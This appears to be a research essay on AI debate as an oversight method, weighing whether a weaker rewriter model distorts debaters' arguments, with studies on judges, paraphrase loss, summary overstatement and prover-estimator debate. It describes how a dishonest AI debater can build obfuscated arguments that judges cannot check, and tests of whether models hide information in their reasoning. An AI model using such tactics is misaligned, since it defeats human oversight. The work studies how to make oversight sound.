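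Deferring to the stronger model isn't enough for a rewriter either, because the rewriter has to pass on the stronger model's reasons. The judge needs only the critic's verdict on whether the solution is right or wrong, and can use it without following the reasons behind it.

### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues used debates with assigned sides and tested both people and models as judges. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each debate they wrote one true and one false statement, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended them in turns of at most 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

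People who heard both sides improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. This result comes from only one of the study's five experiments, which had 507 human participants in total. The starting figure is below 50% partly because the researchers balanced the group so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. The final figure is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate group who heard only one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

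The model judges started from a very different place:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma-3-4B's fall were statistically significant. According to the study's title, people correct their judgments through debate and weaker models don't, but most of these models had little to correct. Carro and colleagues think the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data. After the debate, five of the six models in the table were still far more accurate than the people.

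Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model in the table, is the exception. It was fairly accurate before the debate and fell to roughly chance afterward, so the debate seems to have led it to replace correct answers with wrong ones. The other two small models in the study, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also became less accurate, but their declines were not statistically significant.

To give the models something to correct, Carro and colleagues also instructed half of the judges to hold a false belief about the topic and the other half a true one. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve, and the accuracy of its judges with false beliefs fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, even though they had read a case for the truth. This may reflect how models follow instructions more than how they read, because the prompt asked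 them both to keep to an assigned view and to revise it if the reasons were strong enough.

In further experiments, several model judges discussed the debate as a panel before answering. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority gave way more often when they were right. In panels of three, 25.8% of the minority judges with the correct answer abandoned it, while 17.7% of those with the wrong answer adopted the correct one. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Correct minority judges also reported more confidence beforehand, at least in the panels of three where the judges didn't have to agree.

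This may be because wrong arguments are more persuasive to these models, or because the judges with assigned false beliefs stuck to their instructions more firmly. The pattern reversed when the panels mixed different models with different personas. In mixed panels of seven, 11.1% of correct minority judges gave up their answer, compared with 27.8% of incorrect ones. The reversal was statistically significant with seven judges but not with three. Since the models and the personas changed together, either could have caused the reversal.

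This matters for a developer who plans to check rewrites with several copies of the same model. If only one copy notices that Alice's condition is missing, the others may persuade it during discussion that nothing is wrong.

### Could the rewriter read worse than the judge?

These results suggest that a small rewriter could be a worse reader than even a lay human judge. People became more accurate after reading Claude Opus 4.5's arguments in full, while Gemma-3-4B became much less accurate after reading the same kind of argument. If a model like Gemma-3-4B rewrote those debates, it could remove some of what helped people.

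This is a reason for caution rather than a finding, because the comparison isn't fair. People had more room to improve than Gemma-3-4B, which had more room to get worse. Carro and colleagues also kept the turns short to hold people's attention, and a small model might do better than people in a fifty-page debate.

Reasoning traces are also an imperfect substitute for debate speeches. Training mostly rewards a trace for reaching the right answer, whether or not anyone can read it. A debater writes for a judge, so its argument may be clearer, or its wording may hide a weak step. Developers can train strong models to write more legibly, which would make their arguments easier for a small model to rewrite.

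Judging a debate is also a different skill from restating its arguments. A judge may understand both speeches and still choose the wrong answer because it gave too much weight to one of them. A rewriter with the same bad judgment could still copy every condition correctly. A judge can also reach the right verdict without understanding the argument well enough to restate it. Many of Qwen3.5-35B's correct verdicts may have depended on trusting the critic, which would not have helped it explain the critic's argument to someone else.

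## How much is lost when a weaker model restates a text?

In several experiments closer to a rewriter's job, a model restated what another model or a scientist wrote. These experiments had other purposes, and none showed the rewrites to a judge. Some measured how well a model learns from the rewritten text, and others counted how often a summary claims more than its source. Both measures can reveal damage, but neither shows how many debates a rewriter would spoil.

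### Restating a better mathematician

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* has the clearest capability gap between the model that wrote the text and the model that paraphrased it. It trained Llama-3.3-70B on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has fewer parameters but is better at mathematics. In some runs, Llama first paraphrased Qwen's solutions and then trained on the paraphrases. If the paraphrases had lost something useful, Llama should have learned less from them.

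In one set of runs, Llama paraphrased each solution in a single pass. In another, the researchers grouped paragraphs into chunks of a little over 1,400 characters, and Llama paraphrased each chunk separately. They then tested Llama on new competition problems, keeping only those that Qwen could solve.

| What Llama trained on | Accuracy | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | |
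| Qwen's original solutions | 77% | |
| Solutions paraphrased in chunks | 73% | 11% |
| Solutions paraphrased whole | 53% | 65% |

The last column is calculated from the accuracies. Training on the originals raised Llama's score by 37 points, but training on whole-text paraphrases raised it by only 13, a loss of 24 points.

Some of the 37 points came from formatting rather than mathematics, because Llama often did not mark its final answer in the required way before training. With more lenient grading, it started at 46%, while the scores after training hardly changed. On that basis, the chunked paraphrases lost about 13% of the gain and the whole-text ones about 77%. The researchers also paraphrased only the questions, which did not lower the score (78%), so the loss came from rewriting the solutions.

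When Llama restated a long solution in one pass, its version was often much shorter. The researchers think that paraphrasing overwrites some of the stronger model's ways of reasoning and that the shortening makes this worse.

The same Llama model paraphrased the text both ways, so its mathematical ability can't explain why paraphrasing the whole text at once lost so much more than paraphrasing it in chunks. If anything, Llama had less context when it was given only a chunk. So a large part of the whole-text loss was probably material that Llama could have kept. The good result with chunks doesn't show that Llama understood the solutions, since a model can copy an equation without understanding it.

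The 65% figure also doesn't measure how much content was lost. Qwen's solutions were long and self-correcting, and a model trained on short solutions may learn to write out less of its working. A short, tidy solution could therefore convince a judge and still be worse training material. On the other hand, training averages over thousands of texts, so a few terrible paraphrases would barely affect the score. A judge reads only one rewrite of each speech, so a single terrible one could decide the debate.

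### A paraphrase with almost no loss

An earlier experiment found much less loss. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hiding information in the style of its mathematical working, for example by using numbered and bulleted lists to mean different things. If it was, paraphrasing the working should destroy that information, and a model trained on the paraphrases should do worse than one trained on the original working.

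In the experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the previous model, paraphrased 10,000 worked solutions that had reached correct answers. Anthropic then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases, and tested both copies on 1,500 problems from MATH. Their accuracies were very close. Weaker base models scored much lower overall, but training on paraphrases instead of originals made little difference for them either.

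Before training, Anthropic removed the roughly 10% of paraphrases that were at least 25% shorter or longer than their originals, along with those originals. This was reasonable in a study of hidden information, but a big change in length is also a sign that a paraphraser has left something out or added something. The near-perfect result therefore applies only to the other 90%. Someone running a debate would also have to handle the speeches whose paraphrases change length this much.

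Anthropic also paraphrased the working in chunks, which gave worse results than paraphrasing the whole text at once. This seems to contradict the Llama experiment, but the researchers used a different prompt for the chunked versions and did not filter them by length, so we can't attribute the worse results to the chunking itself.

Another test suggests that training a model on a text is a fairly insensitive way to measure what the text has lost. When Anthropic deleted 5% of the words at random, a model trained on the damaged text did only slightly worse. Deleting 20% hurt performance much more. In Alice's speech about kidney stones, 5% would be about four words, enough to lose "only because". Similar damage in a debate could reverse the meaning of an argument but hardly affect the results of a training experiment.

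### How a double-check became an error

Anthropic published a few of the paraphrases, and one contains this sort of damage. The problem is to find the cosecant of 330°. The cosecant is 1 divided by the sine, and the sine of 330° is −1/2, so the answer is −2.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets −2 in its working and then checks the result, noting that 330° is in the part of the circle where sines are negative. The paraphrase introduces this check accurately, with "Let's verify this result." The model gets −2 again and continues, "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The paraphrase changes this to "This is wrong. Let's double-check this computation."

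The original expresses a passing doubt about a correct answer, but the paraphrase rejects the answer. A smaller error occurs a few lines earlier, where the paraphrase gives the sine of 30° as "about" 1/2 instead of exactly 1/2.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have understood the trigonometry despite these errors. Anthropic had given it rules for standardising the text, and the paraphrases are full of stock phrases such as "Doing substitution". "This is wrong" also appears in the paraphrase of a problem about rectangles, where the original contains only a remark about making things too complicated. A chunked paraphrase of the same problem contains the line "This doesn't help with X", in which X looks like a blank that the model left unfilled. So the instructions probably supplied a set phrase for changes of direction, and the model used it too freely.

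A neutral style for debate would need similar rules. If a rule gives every hesitation the same wording, the rewriter may turn mild doubts into admissions of error.

The model trained on the paraphrases also picked up the phrase. In its own attempt at the problem, it works out the correct coordinates for 330°, then writes "This is wrong" and tries something else. This habit evidently did little harm to its accuracy on MATH, since a model can ignore its own mistaken remark and continue. But a judge who read the same words in Alice's speech would think she had conceded the point.

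### Why do the two experiments disagree?

The best-supported explanation is length. In the Llama experiment, the same model paraphrased the same solutions both in chunks and as whole texts, and the set of paraphrases that often came out much shorter lost about six times as much of the gain. Anthropic removed paraphrases whose length had changed a lot. It also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue any paraphrase that hit the output limit, so that long texts were not cut off.

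The capability gap may matter too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are successive models from one developer, while Llama and Qwen come from different developers. Before training, Llama solved only 40% of a set of problems, all of which Qwen had solved. We have no equivalent figure for the two Claude models, so we can't say how much wider the gap between Llama and Qwen was. The texts also differed. Llama was paraphrasing solutions to olympiad problems, which are generally harder than those in MATH, and Anthropic kept only reasoning that reached the right answer.

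The paraphrases did not hurt the weaker base models much either. They should have hurt those models more if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model had coped only because it was good enough to fill in whatever the paraphrases left out.

To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to hold the length steady and vary only the gap in ability between the author and the paraphraser, for instance by giving the same solutions to stronger and weaker paraphrasers. The two existing experiments suggest that shortening is dangerous, but they provide much less evidence about how the loss grows as the gap widens.

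### What happens to expert prose?

Mathematics may be unusually easy to restate because a paraphraser can leave the equations unchanged. Most expert writing has to be reworded, and the conditions on its claims are often expressed by small words or the tense of a verb.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific papers from ten models and looked for three ways a summary can become broader than its source. It may drop a quantity or a restriction to particular people, as in "the drug is effective". It may change the past tense to the present, so that a result from one group sounds like a general truth. It may also turn a finding into a recommendation.

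The table is based on 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion. It shows the rise above that 20%. For example, 89 of Llama 3.3's plain summaries contained a broad conclusion, a rise of 69 points. For some models, Peters and Chin-Yee also tried a prompt that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
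| Claude 2 | −1 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |

Telling models to be accurate made most of them worse, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the exception. Across the study, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly twice as high with this prompt as with a plain request, with an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 3.3 times. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, but they did not test this. Making the models' word choice less random lowered the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

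The model that paraphrased Qwen's solutions is at the bottom of the table, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which paraphrased the Claude reasoning, is near the top. Those experiments may therefore also disagree because some models restate text more carefully than others, whatever the gap in ability between them and the original writer. The versions of Claude may not be identical, though, and summarising medicine is very different from paraphrasing algebra.

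One of the worst examples concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original abstract concluded that two different weekly doses were better than a placebo at improving blood sugar control through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were taking certain other treatments. It also concluded that the drug had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's version called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim of safety that the quoted conclusion did not make.

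In a subtler example, an abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk. Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change from past to present tense, but it also turns an association into a cause. Such a change would matter a great deal in Alice's debate, because a debater who had carefully avoided claiming causation would have to defend a causal claim.

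Some of the changes they counted are less serious. Another summary says coffee "does not significantly increase" a kind of irregular heartbeat, where the abstract says it did not do so in the study. That would mislead few judges. The rates in the table therefore overstate how often a summary does real harm. They also come from a task that requires shortening, so a rewriter allowed to keep the original length should lose fewer conditions.

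Shortening doesn't fully explain why the models' conclusions were broader than the articles', though. People wrote summaries of 100 of the medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and these were not significantly broader than the articles. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized the same articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high as in the human summaries. This is a demanding comparison, because the human writers were experts addressing other experts, but it shows that a summary can be short without broadening the conclusions.

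The problem persists in more recent models. *Faithful by Design* (2026) examined 1,800 summaries of clinical trials on cancer, mental health and type 2 diabetes that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for several audiences. Supplying the models with facts from a database of medical research made the summaries more faithful. But the study concludes that automatic measures of faithfulness were worst at detecting the errors with the most serious consequences for patients. A low error rate from such a measure would therefore be weak evidence that a rewriter is safe.

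### Are more capable models more faithful?

Peters and Chin-Yee found that better models did not consistently restate texts more faithfully, which suggests that misunderstanding did not cause most of the damage. Llama 3.3 was much worse than Llama 2, and ChatGPT-4o was worse than GPT-4 Turbo, which was worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training models to please users rewards confident, widely applicable answers over cautious ones.

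Those models are all old, but current ones still overstate their sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied research reports in which a model draws conclusions from many documents. For each conclusion, one program searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for conditions and contrary evidence. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant the conclusion was materially stronger than the evidence.

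GPT-5.6 Luna and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well. Depending on the set of questions, 23% to 32% of Luna's conclusions scored 3 or more (lower is better), compared with 25% to 27% of Sol's. Claude Opus 5.5 (45% to 54%) did only a little better than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 (46% to 60%). The difference between the GPT and Claude models was much larger than the difference between sizes. Gemini Deep Research did worst, at 85% to 93%.

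This is harder than restating one speech, because the model has to weigh conflicting sources and decide what they show together. Luna also opened only 19% of the pages it cited, so some of its errors may come from not reading the sources rather than from restating them badly. A rewriter would be given the whole speech. The scores come from a model, which may have its own blind spots.

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, compared what models recognise with what they write. He took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and asked models whether anyone had already studied them. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but in its ordinary answers it said so plainly only 8% of the time and tended to make the questions sound partly settled. All six leading systems had such a gap, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points.

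When Zyskind gave 22 models identical papers, the more capable ones made better judgments, but their answers differed more from those judgments. The models had trouble reporting the absence of a finding, but when a question had been studied and they had the relevant papers, they said so in 88% to 100% of ordinary answers.

The models were giving their own answers, not restating someone else's argument. But a rewriter could fail in the same way, by recognising that a claim is uncertain and still stating it as settled. If so, a stronger rewriter would misunderstand less but might overstate claims just as often, or even more often.

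### Is restating easier than writing?

A more optimistic view is that a small model can restate a text it could never have written, because the facts and reasoning are already on the page and the model only has to change their presentation. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes rephrasing as "a much more constrained task than open-ended generation" and argues that the rephrasing model does not have to be the source of the knowledge.

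The evidence comes from work on training data. Developers are running short of good web text, so they have models rephrase existing pages and train new models on the results. *BeyondWeb* compared Llama models of three sizes as rephrasers. New models scored 45.5% when trained on ordinary web text alone. When trained on a mixture of web text and rephrased text, they scored 47.3% with a one-billion-parameter rephraser, 48.8% with three billion and 49.2% with eight billion. Most of the gain from using a larger rephraser came between one and three billion parameters.

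General ability also mattered little. *BeyondWeb* compared four rephrasers with seven to fourteen billion parameters. OLMo-2-7B scored lowest of the four on standard tests but produced the best training data. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the results differed by only one percentage point.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested a wider range of model sizes. They had five Gemma 3 models turn web pages into mathematical word problems with solutions, then trained new models on a mix of these problems and the original pages. The new models' scores are averages over twelve tests.

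| Size of the rephraser | Score of a new model with 1.2 billion parameters | Score of a new model with 6.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 16.85 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 16.69 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 17.06 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 16.69 |

The smallest rephraser was clearly worse, but above one billion parameters, size made no consistent difference. If restating an argument faithfully were as easy as this rephrasing, a trusted rewriter could be far weaker than the debaters without doing much harm.

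But these scores don't measure faithfulness. Niklaus and colleagues also examined 1,000 word problems from each of two other small models. All of Qwen3-1.7B's outputs contained a distinct problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2-1.7B's had a complete solution. Yet SmolLM2's outputs were better training data, and the researchers think this is because they were varied while Qwen3's were repetitive. A rewriter that left about a third of the arguments unfinished would be unsuitable for a debate, even if its outputs made good training data.

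The task also differs from rewriting a debater's argument. A model turning a web page into a word problem can choose what to include, and nobody loses if it ignores an awkward condition. Most web pages are also much easier to follow than an expert argument. The threshold seemed to rise with a more complicated prompt, which asked the rephraser to plan first and then rewrite the page in the original author's voice. The scores were 13.29 with the 270-million-parameter model, 13.72 with one billion and 14.58 with four billion. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompt's several steps. That prompt is probably closer to what a debate rewriter would have to do.

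Practice at rewriting may matter more than model size. Niklaus and colleagues note that SmolLM2's training included explicit rewriting tasks. *RePro* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model based on Qwen3-4B to rephrase text faithfully. New models learned more from its output than from text that GPT-4o was prompted to rephrase. This comparison again concerns the text's value for training, but it suggests that developers can improve a small model's rewriting ability.

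Even shortening can be useful for some kinds of text. In *From Data to Device* (2026), Qwen3-8B rephrased German web pages that had scored poorly for educational value. The text shrank from 83.9 billion tokens to 73.3 billion, and models trained on it did about as well as models trained on pages of higher original quality. The researchers think the rephrasing mostly removed repetition and chatter. Llama's shortened versions of Qwen's mathematics had the opposite effect, presumably because a worked solution contains less unnecessary text. Debaters' speeches will contain both padding and necessary steps, and a rewriter that can't follow the argument may be unable to tell them apart.

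## Why might correct expert arguments lose more than simple wrong ones?

A rewriter can ruin an argument by cutting one necessary step that it mistakes for padding, and a longer argument gives it more chances to do so. If correct answers tend to need longer arguments than wrong ones, rewriting will hurt the correct side more, even when the rewriter treats both speeches alike. This uneven loss lowers the correct side's chance of winning and, since one side always wins, raises the wrong side's chance by the same amount.

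### A small model of the damage

A simple calculation can illustrate how large the effect could be, though nobody has measured its inputs.

Suppose an argument has n steps, and the rewriter restates each step accurately enough with probability s. Suppose also that its errors are independent, so that spoiling one step makes it no more likely to spoil another, and that the argument fails if it loses any step. Then:

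> chance that the whole argument survives = sⁿ

With s = 0.95, a two-step argument survives 90% of the time, but a twelve-step one only 54%.

Now suppose the correct side wins 80% of debates when its argument arrives intact and 40% when it arrives broken:

> correct side's win rate = 40% + 40% × sⁿ

The 80% is close to the 84% of the time that judges picked the correct answer in Michael and colleagues' human debates about short stories. The 40% is a guess, but in 46% of those judges' mistakes, the debater for the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, so losing one could plausibly do serious harm to the correct side's chances.

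With these numbers, the correct side wins about 76% of debates with a two-step argument and 62% with a twelve-step one. Other values of s give different results:

| Chance that each step survives | Win rate with two steps | Win rate with twelve steps | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 79% | 75% | 4 |
| 95% | 76% | 62% | 14 |
| 90% | 72% | 51% | 21 |
| 80% | 66% | 43% | 23 |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 10 |

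The difference between the two win rates is largest when s is about 84%. Below that, the rewriter spoils so many of the short arguments that the gap narrows. In this model, a mediocre rewriter is therefore the most unfair, although a terrible one spoils more arguments overall.

Both win rates in the table are for correct arguments, so the model only shows that longer correct arguments win less often. For correct arguments to lose more than wrong ones, the wrong side must also be able to make its case in fewer or easier steps.

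### How much depends on the assumptions?

Real errors probably cluster, because a rewriter that misreads a definition will misstate every step that uses it. If the average error rate stays the same, clustering helps long arguments, since further errors do no more harm to an argument that has already lost a necessary step. At the extreme, the rewriter ruins every step in 5% of speeches and makes no errors in the rest. Arguments of any length then survive 95% of the time, and the correct side wins 78% of debates. In a milder case, the rewriter makes no errors on half of all topics and spoils 10% of steps on the other half. Twelve-step arguments then win 66% of debates, compared with 62% if errors are independent.

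Many arguments also don't need every step. Suppose the twelve steps form two separate lines of six, either of which is enough to establish the conclusion. At least one line survives 93% of the time, which raises the win rate to 77%, assuming the judge isn't put off by a failed line.

The model treats an argument as either intact or broken, but a judge may be only slightly less convinced by a speech with one gap. If the correct side lost only a proportional share of the 40 points for each lost step, such as a twelfth for one step of twelve, it would lose two points on average at any length. So the large difference in the model comes from assuming that a single lost step loses all 40 points.

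The model probably also overstates how often expert arguments win, because it gives every step the same chance of surviving the rewrite. A claim about reaction rates is harder to restate than a claim about passports. If simple steps survive 99% of the time and expert steps 90%, a simple two-step argument wins 79% of debates and an expert twelve-step argument wins 51%.

The loss is also smaller when the judge is weak, because such a judge gains little from even an intact argument. Suppose a judge below the ability floor that Elasky and colleagues describe picks the correct side 55% of the time when that side's argument is intact and 50% when it is broken. The difference in accuracy between two-step and twelve-step arguments would then be less than two percentage points.

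### Why might the truth need more steps?

A debater defending a wrong answer can use any argument that might convince the judge, including a short one in familiar words that a weak rewriter will restate without trouble. An honest debater has to choose among sound arguments, and there may not be a short one.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe this problem after running debates on physics puzzles with human debaters and judges. They think experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step. Experts' concepts make their reasoning compact, and they often trust those concepts because of long experience. Without the concepts, the argument gets much longer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about computations. A version that another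 AI could judge may be short, while the version that a person could judge is too long for the AI to write out.

A rewriter that avoids jargon has the same difficulty, as with Alice's word "confounds", because explaining an expert concept adds steps.

Barnes and Christiano drew part of an honest physics argument as a tree, with each claim resting on the claims below it. Less than half of the tree contained about 30 claims. Many of the disagreements at the ends of the branches were so small that the judge had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect. If an argument needed 30 steps, and each survived rewriting 95% of the time, the whole argument would survive only 21% of the time and win 49% of debates.

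Wrong arguments can be much more compact than correct ones. According to *Writeup*, dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. A rewriter could restate each claim perfectly and still leave the misleading approach in place.

One of the physics debates in *Writeup* was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The ice does displace more water than before, but the ice and air together do not, and the water spills over only if the total increases. To expose the trick, the honest debater has to explain that "the iceberg" can mean either the ice alone or the ice and air together. *Writeup* reports that this didn't work reliably in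 the short speeches allowed. A rewriter that used "the iceberg" for both meanings would make the honest debater's objection meaningless but leave the dishonest argument unchanged.

### Do the errors themselves favour the wrong side?

A single mistake introduced in rewriting can make a correct argument fail, but a wrong argument already contains a mistake, and adding another will rarely make it support the correct answer. The rewriter may even help the wrong side by removing a claim that the correct side was about to attack.

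This reason for expecting uneven loss is weaker than it sounds, though, because garbling can make any argument less convincing. A wrong argument can lose a debate that way without becoming right.

More seriously, the rewriter's errors may tend to move claims towards what is familiar to it, as when it "corrects" Alice's surprising claim about kidney stones. Rewriting would then distort correct but unfamiliar claims more than familiar mistakes. A common view can even override a model's correct answer, as happened with many of the minority judges in Carro and colleagues' panels.

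This tendency might help the correct side on average across all questions, because familiar views are usually right. But people don't need a debate when the familiar answer is right and the judge already accepts it. Debate is most valuable when the judge would otherwise be wrong, and in those cases the familiar answer is more likely to be wrong too.

### Why might the wrong side lose more?

Wrong arguments can also be long and technical, and some persuade mainly through the kind of jargon and padding that swayed people in Liu and colleagues' study. Rewriting such a passage in plain words may help the judge notice how little substance it has. But a weak rewriter could also turn an empty passage into a clear and plausible claim, giving the wrong side a better argument than it made.

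We can extend the model to allow for damage to both speeches. Suppose each step still survives 95% of the time, and the correct side wins 95% of debates when only its opponent's argument is broken and 60% when both are. These two win rates are also guesses.

| Steps in the correct argument | Steps in the wrong argument | Correct side's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 78% |
| 12 | 2 | 63% |
| 2 | 12 | 83% |
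| 12 | 12 | 70% |

Without a rewriter, the correct side would win 80% of these debates. Even a clumsy rewriter raises that rate when only the wrong side needs a long argument. When both sides need twelve steps, the correct side still loses ten points, because it started well ahead. Breaking the correct side's argument lowers its win rate by 40 points, while breaking the wrong side's raises it by only 15. More generally, if debate works well, garbling both speeches equally will tend to move the judge back towards guessing.

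Debaters can repair the damage in later turns. Suppose a debater notices 80% of its spoiled steps and restates them, and each repair survives rewriting 95% of the time. Only 1.2% of steps then remain spoiled, and a debater with a twelve-step argument wins 75% of debates instead of 62%. Some evidence suggests that these chances to respond matter. In a third of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had ended the debate after a single round or immediately after switching answers, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning.

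These repairs would take up words that the debater could have used to address its opponent's argument. The 95% is also probably too high, since the same rewriter has to restate the repair.

The strongest reason to doubt that correct expert arguments lose more than simple wrong ones is that a judge can settle a whole debate by checking one small point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI, the programmer, proposes a large change to a program. Another AI, the reviewer, claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces what the function does, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to check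 which version is installed.

The rewriter could misstate most of the programmer's original explanation without changing this verdict, as long as it got the point about versions right and kept enough context to show why that point matters. If that takes two steps rather than twelve, the expert's argument is about as likely to survive rewriting as a simple one. This also particularly helps the correct side, because it can win by refuting the wrong argument, and a refutation may be much shorter than a full case for the truth.

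But the debaters can narrow the dispute like this only if the correct side knows where its opponent's mistake is.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build what they call an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that neither debater can find.

A simple example is RSA-2048, a huge number known to have smaller prime factors, although nobody has found them. The honest debater uses a test that shows the number isn't prime, and can prove that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. A debater who always knew which one to challenge could keep narrowing the range until it found a factor, but no known method can find one efficiently.

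Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. But they also describe a more general method. To defend a false answer, the dishonest debater picks a claim A that has about an even chance of being true, then argues that A is true and that A implies the answer. Exactly one of the two statements is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can split each statement again in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, only one of which is false. A judge who checks a few at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

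A correct argument can look the same as an obfuscated one. It too may have many steps, all necessary, and the dishonest debater can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in the obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano say they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, so the arguments may be less robust than they seemed.

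### Would a weak rewriter blunt obfuscated arguments?

A rewriter could make obfuscation more effective by adding real errors to honest arguments. In the model, a twelve-step argument has at least one spoiled step 46% of the time. When the dishonest debater claims there is a mistake somewhere, it will then often be right about the rewritten version the judge reads. If the debater can also read the rewrite, it can look for the spoiled step and point to it.

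The honest debater's reply to an obfuscated argument is also fragile. It might write:

> One of these two claims must be false, because the test shows that the number has factors. I can't tell which.

A rewriter that doesn't see why this is a good objection might produce:

> I am not sure whether either of these claims is false.

In this invented example, the original contains a definite objection and an admission of ignorance, but the rewrite keeps only the admission. The judge would probably conclude that the honest debater had no answer.

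On the other hand, a rewriter would damage the obfuscated argument too. If the dishonest debater wrote out all 1,024 statements and the rewriter spoiled 5% of them, the argument would have about 51 new errors. Some of these might be obvious, and the argument would lose the advantage of having only one flaw that nobody can find. A rewriter that drastically shortened the argument might also leave the judge with only an unsupported claim.

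Rewriting would therefore probably make long arguments less trustworthy, whichever side they support. That helps the honest side when its argument is short, as in the example about factors if the judge accepts the test, but hurts it when the truth also needs a long argument, which is the case that worried Barnes and Christiano. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different debate rules to deal with obfuscated arguments. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the case for it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each claim is true, not find the false one. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low and breaks that claim down further. The process repeats until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge.

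The prover is rewarded for finding errors in the estimator's probabilities, and larger errors bring larger rewards. Suppose the prover presents ten claims and one is false, but nobody knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimator's probability is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again among ten smaller claims, the estimator is off by at most one point, so hiding it gains the prover very little.

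The cost of this rule is that an estimator can also doubt a correct argument. If the conclusion needs every claim to be true, a little doubt about each of them adds up to a lot of doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require correct arguments to be stable, which they measure with a number ρ (rho). If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, then:

> chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

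The paper's example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, the majority survives even when up to a sixth of all the studies are badly flawed, and ρ is 4. For a conclusion that depends on all twelve of its claims, ρ is 12.

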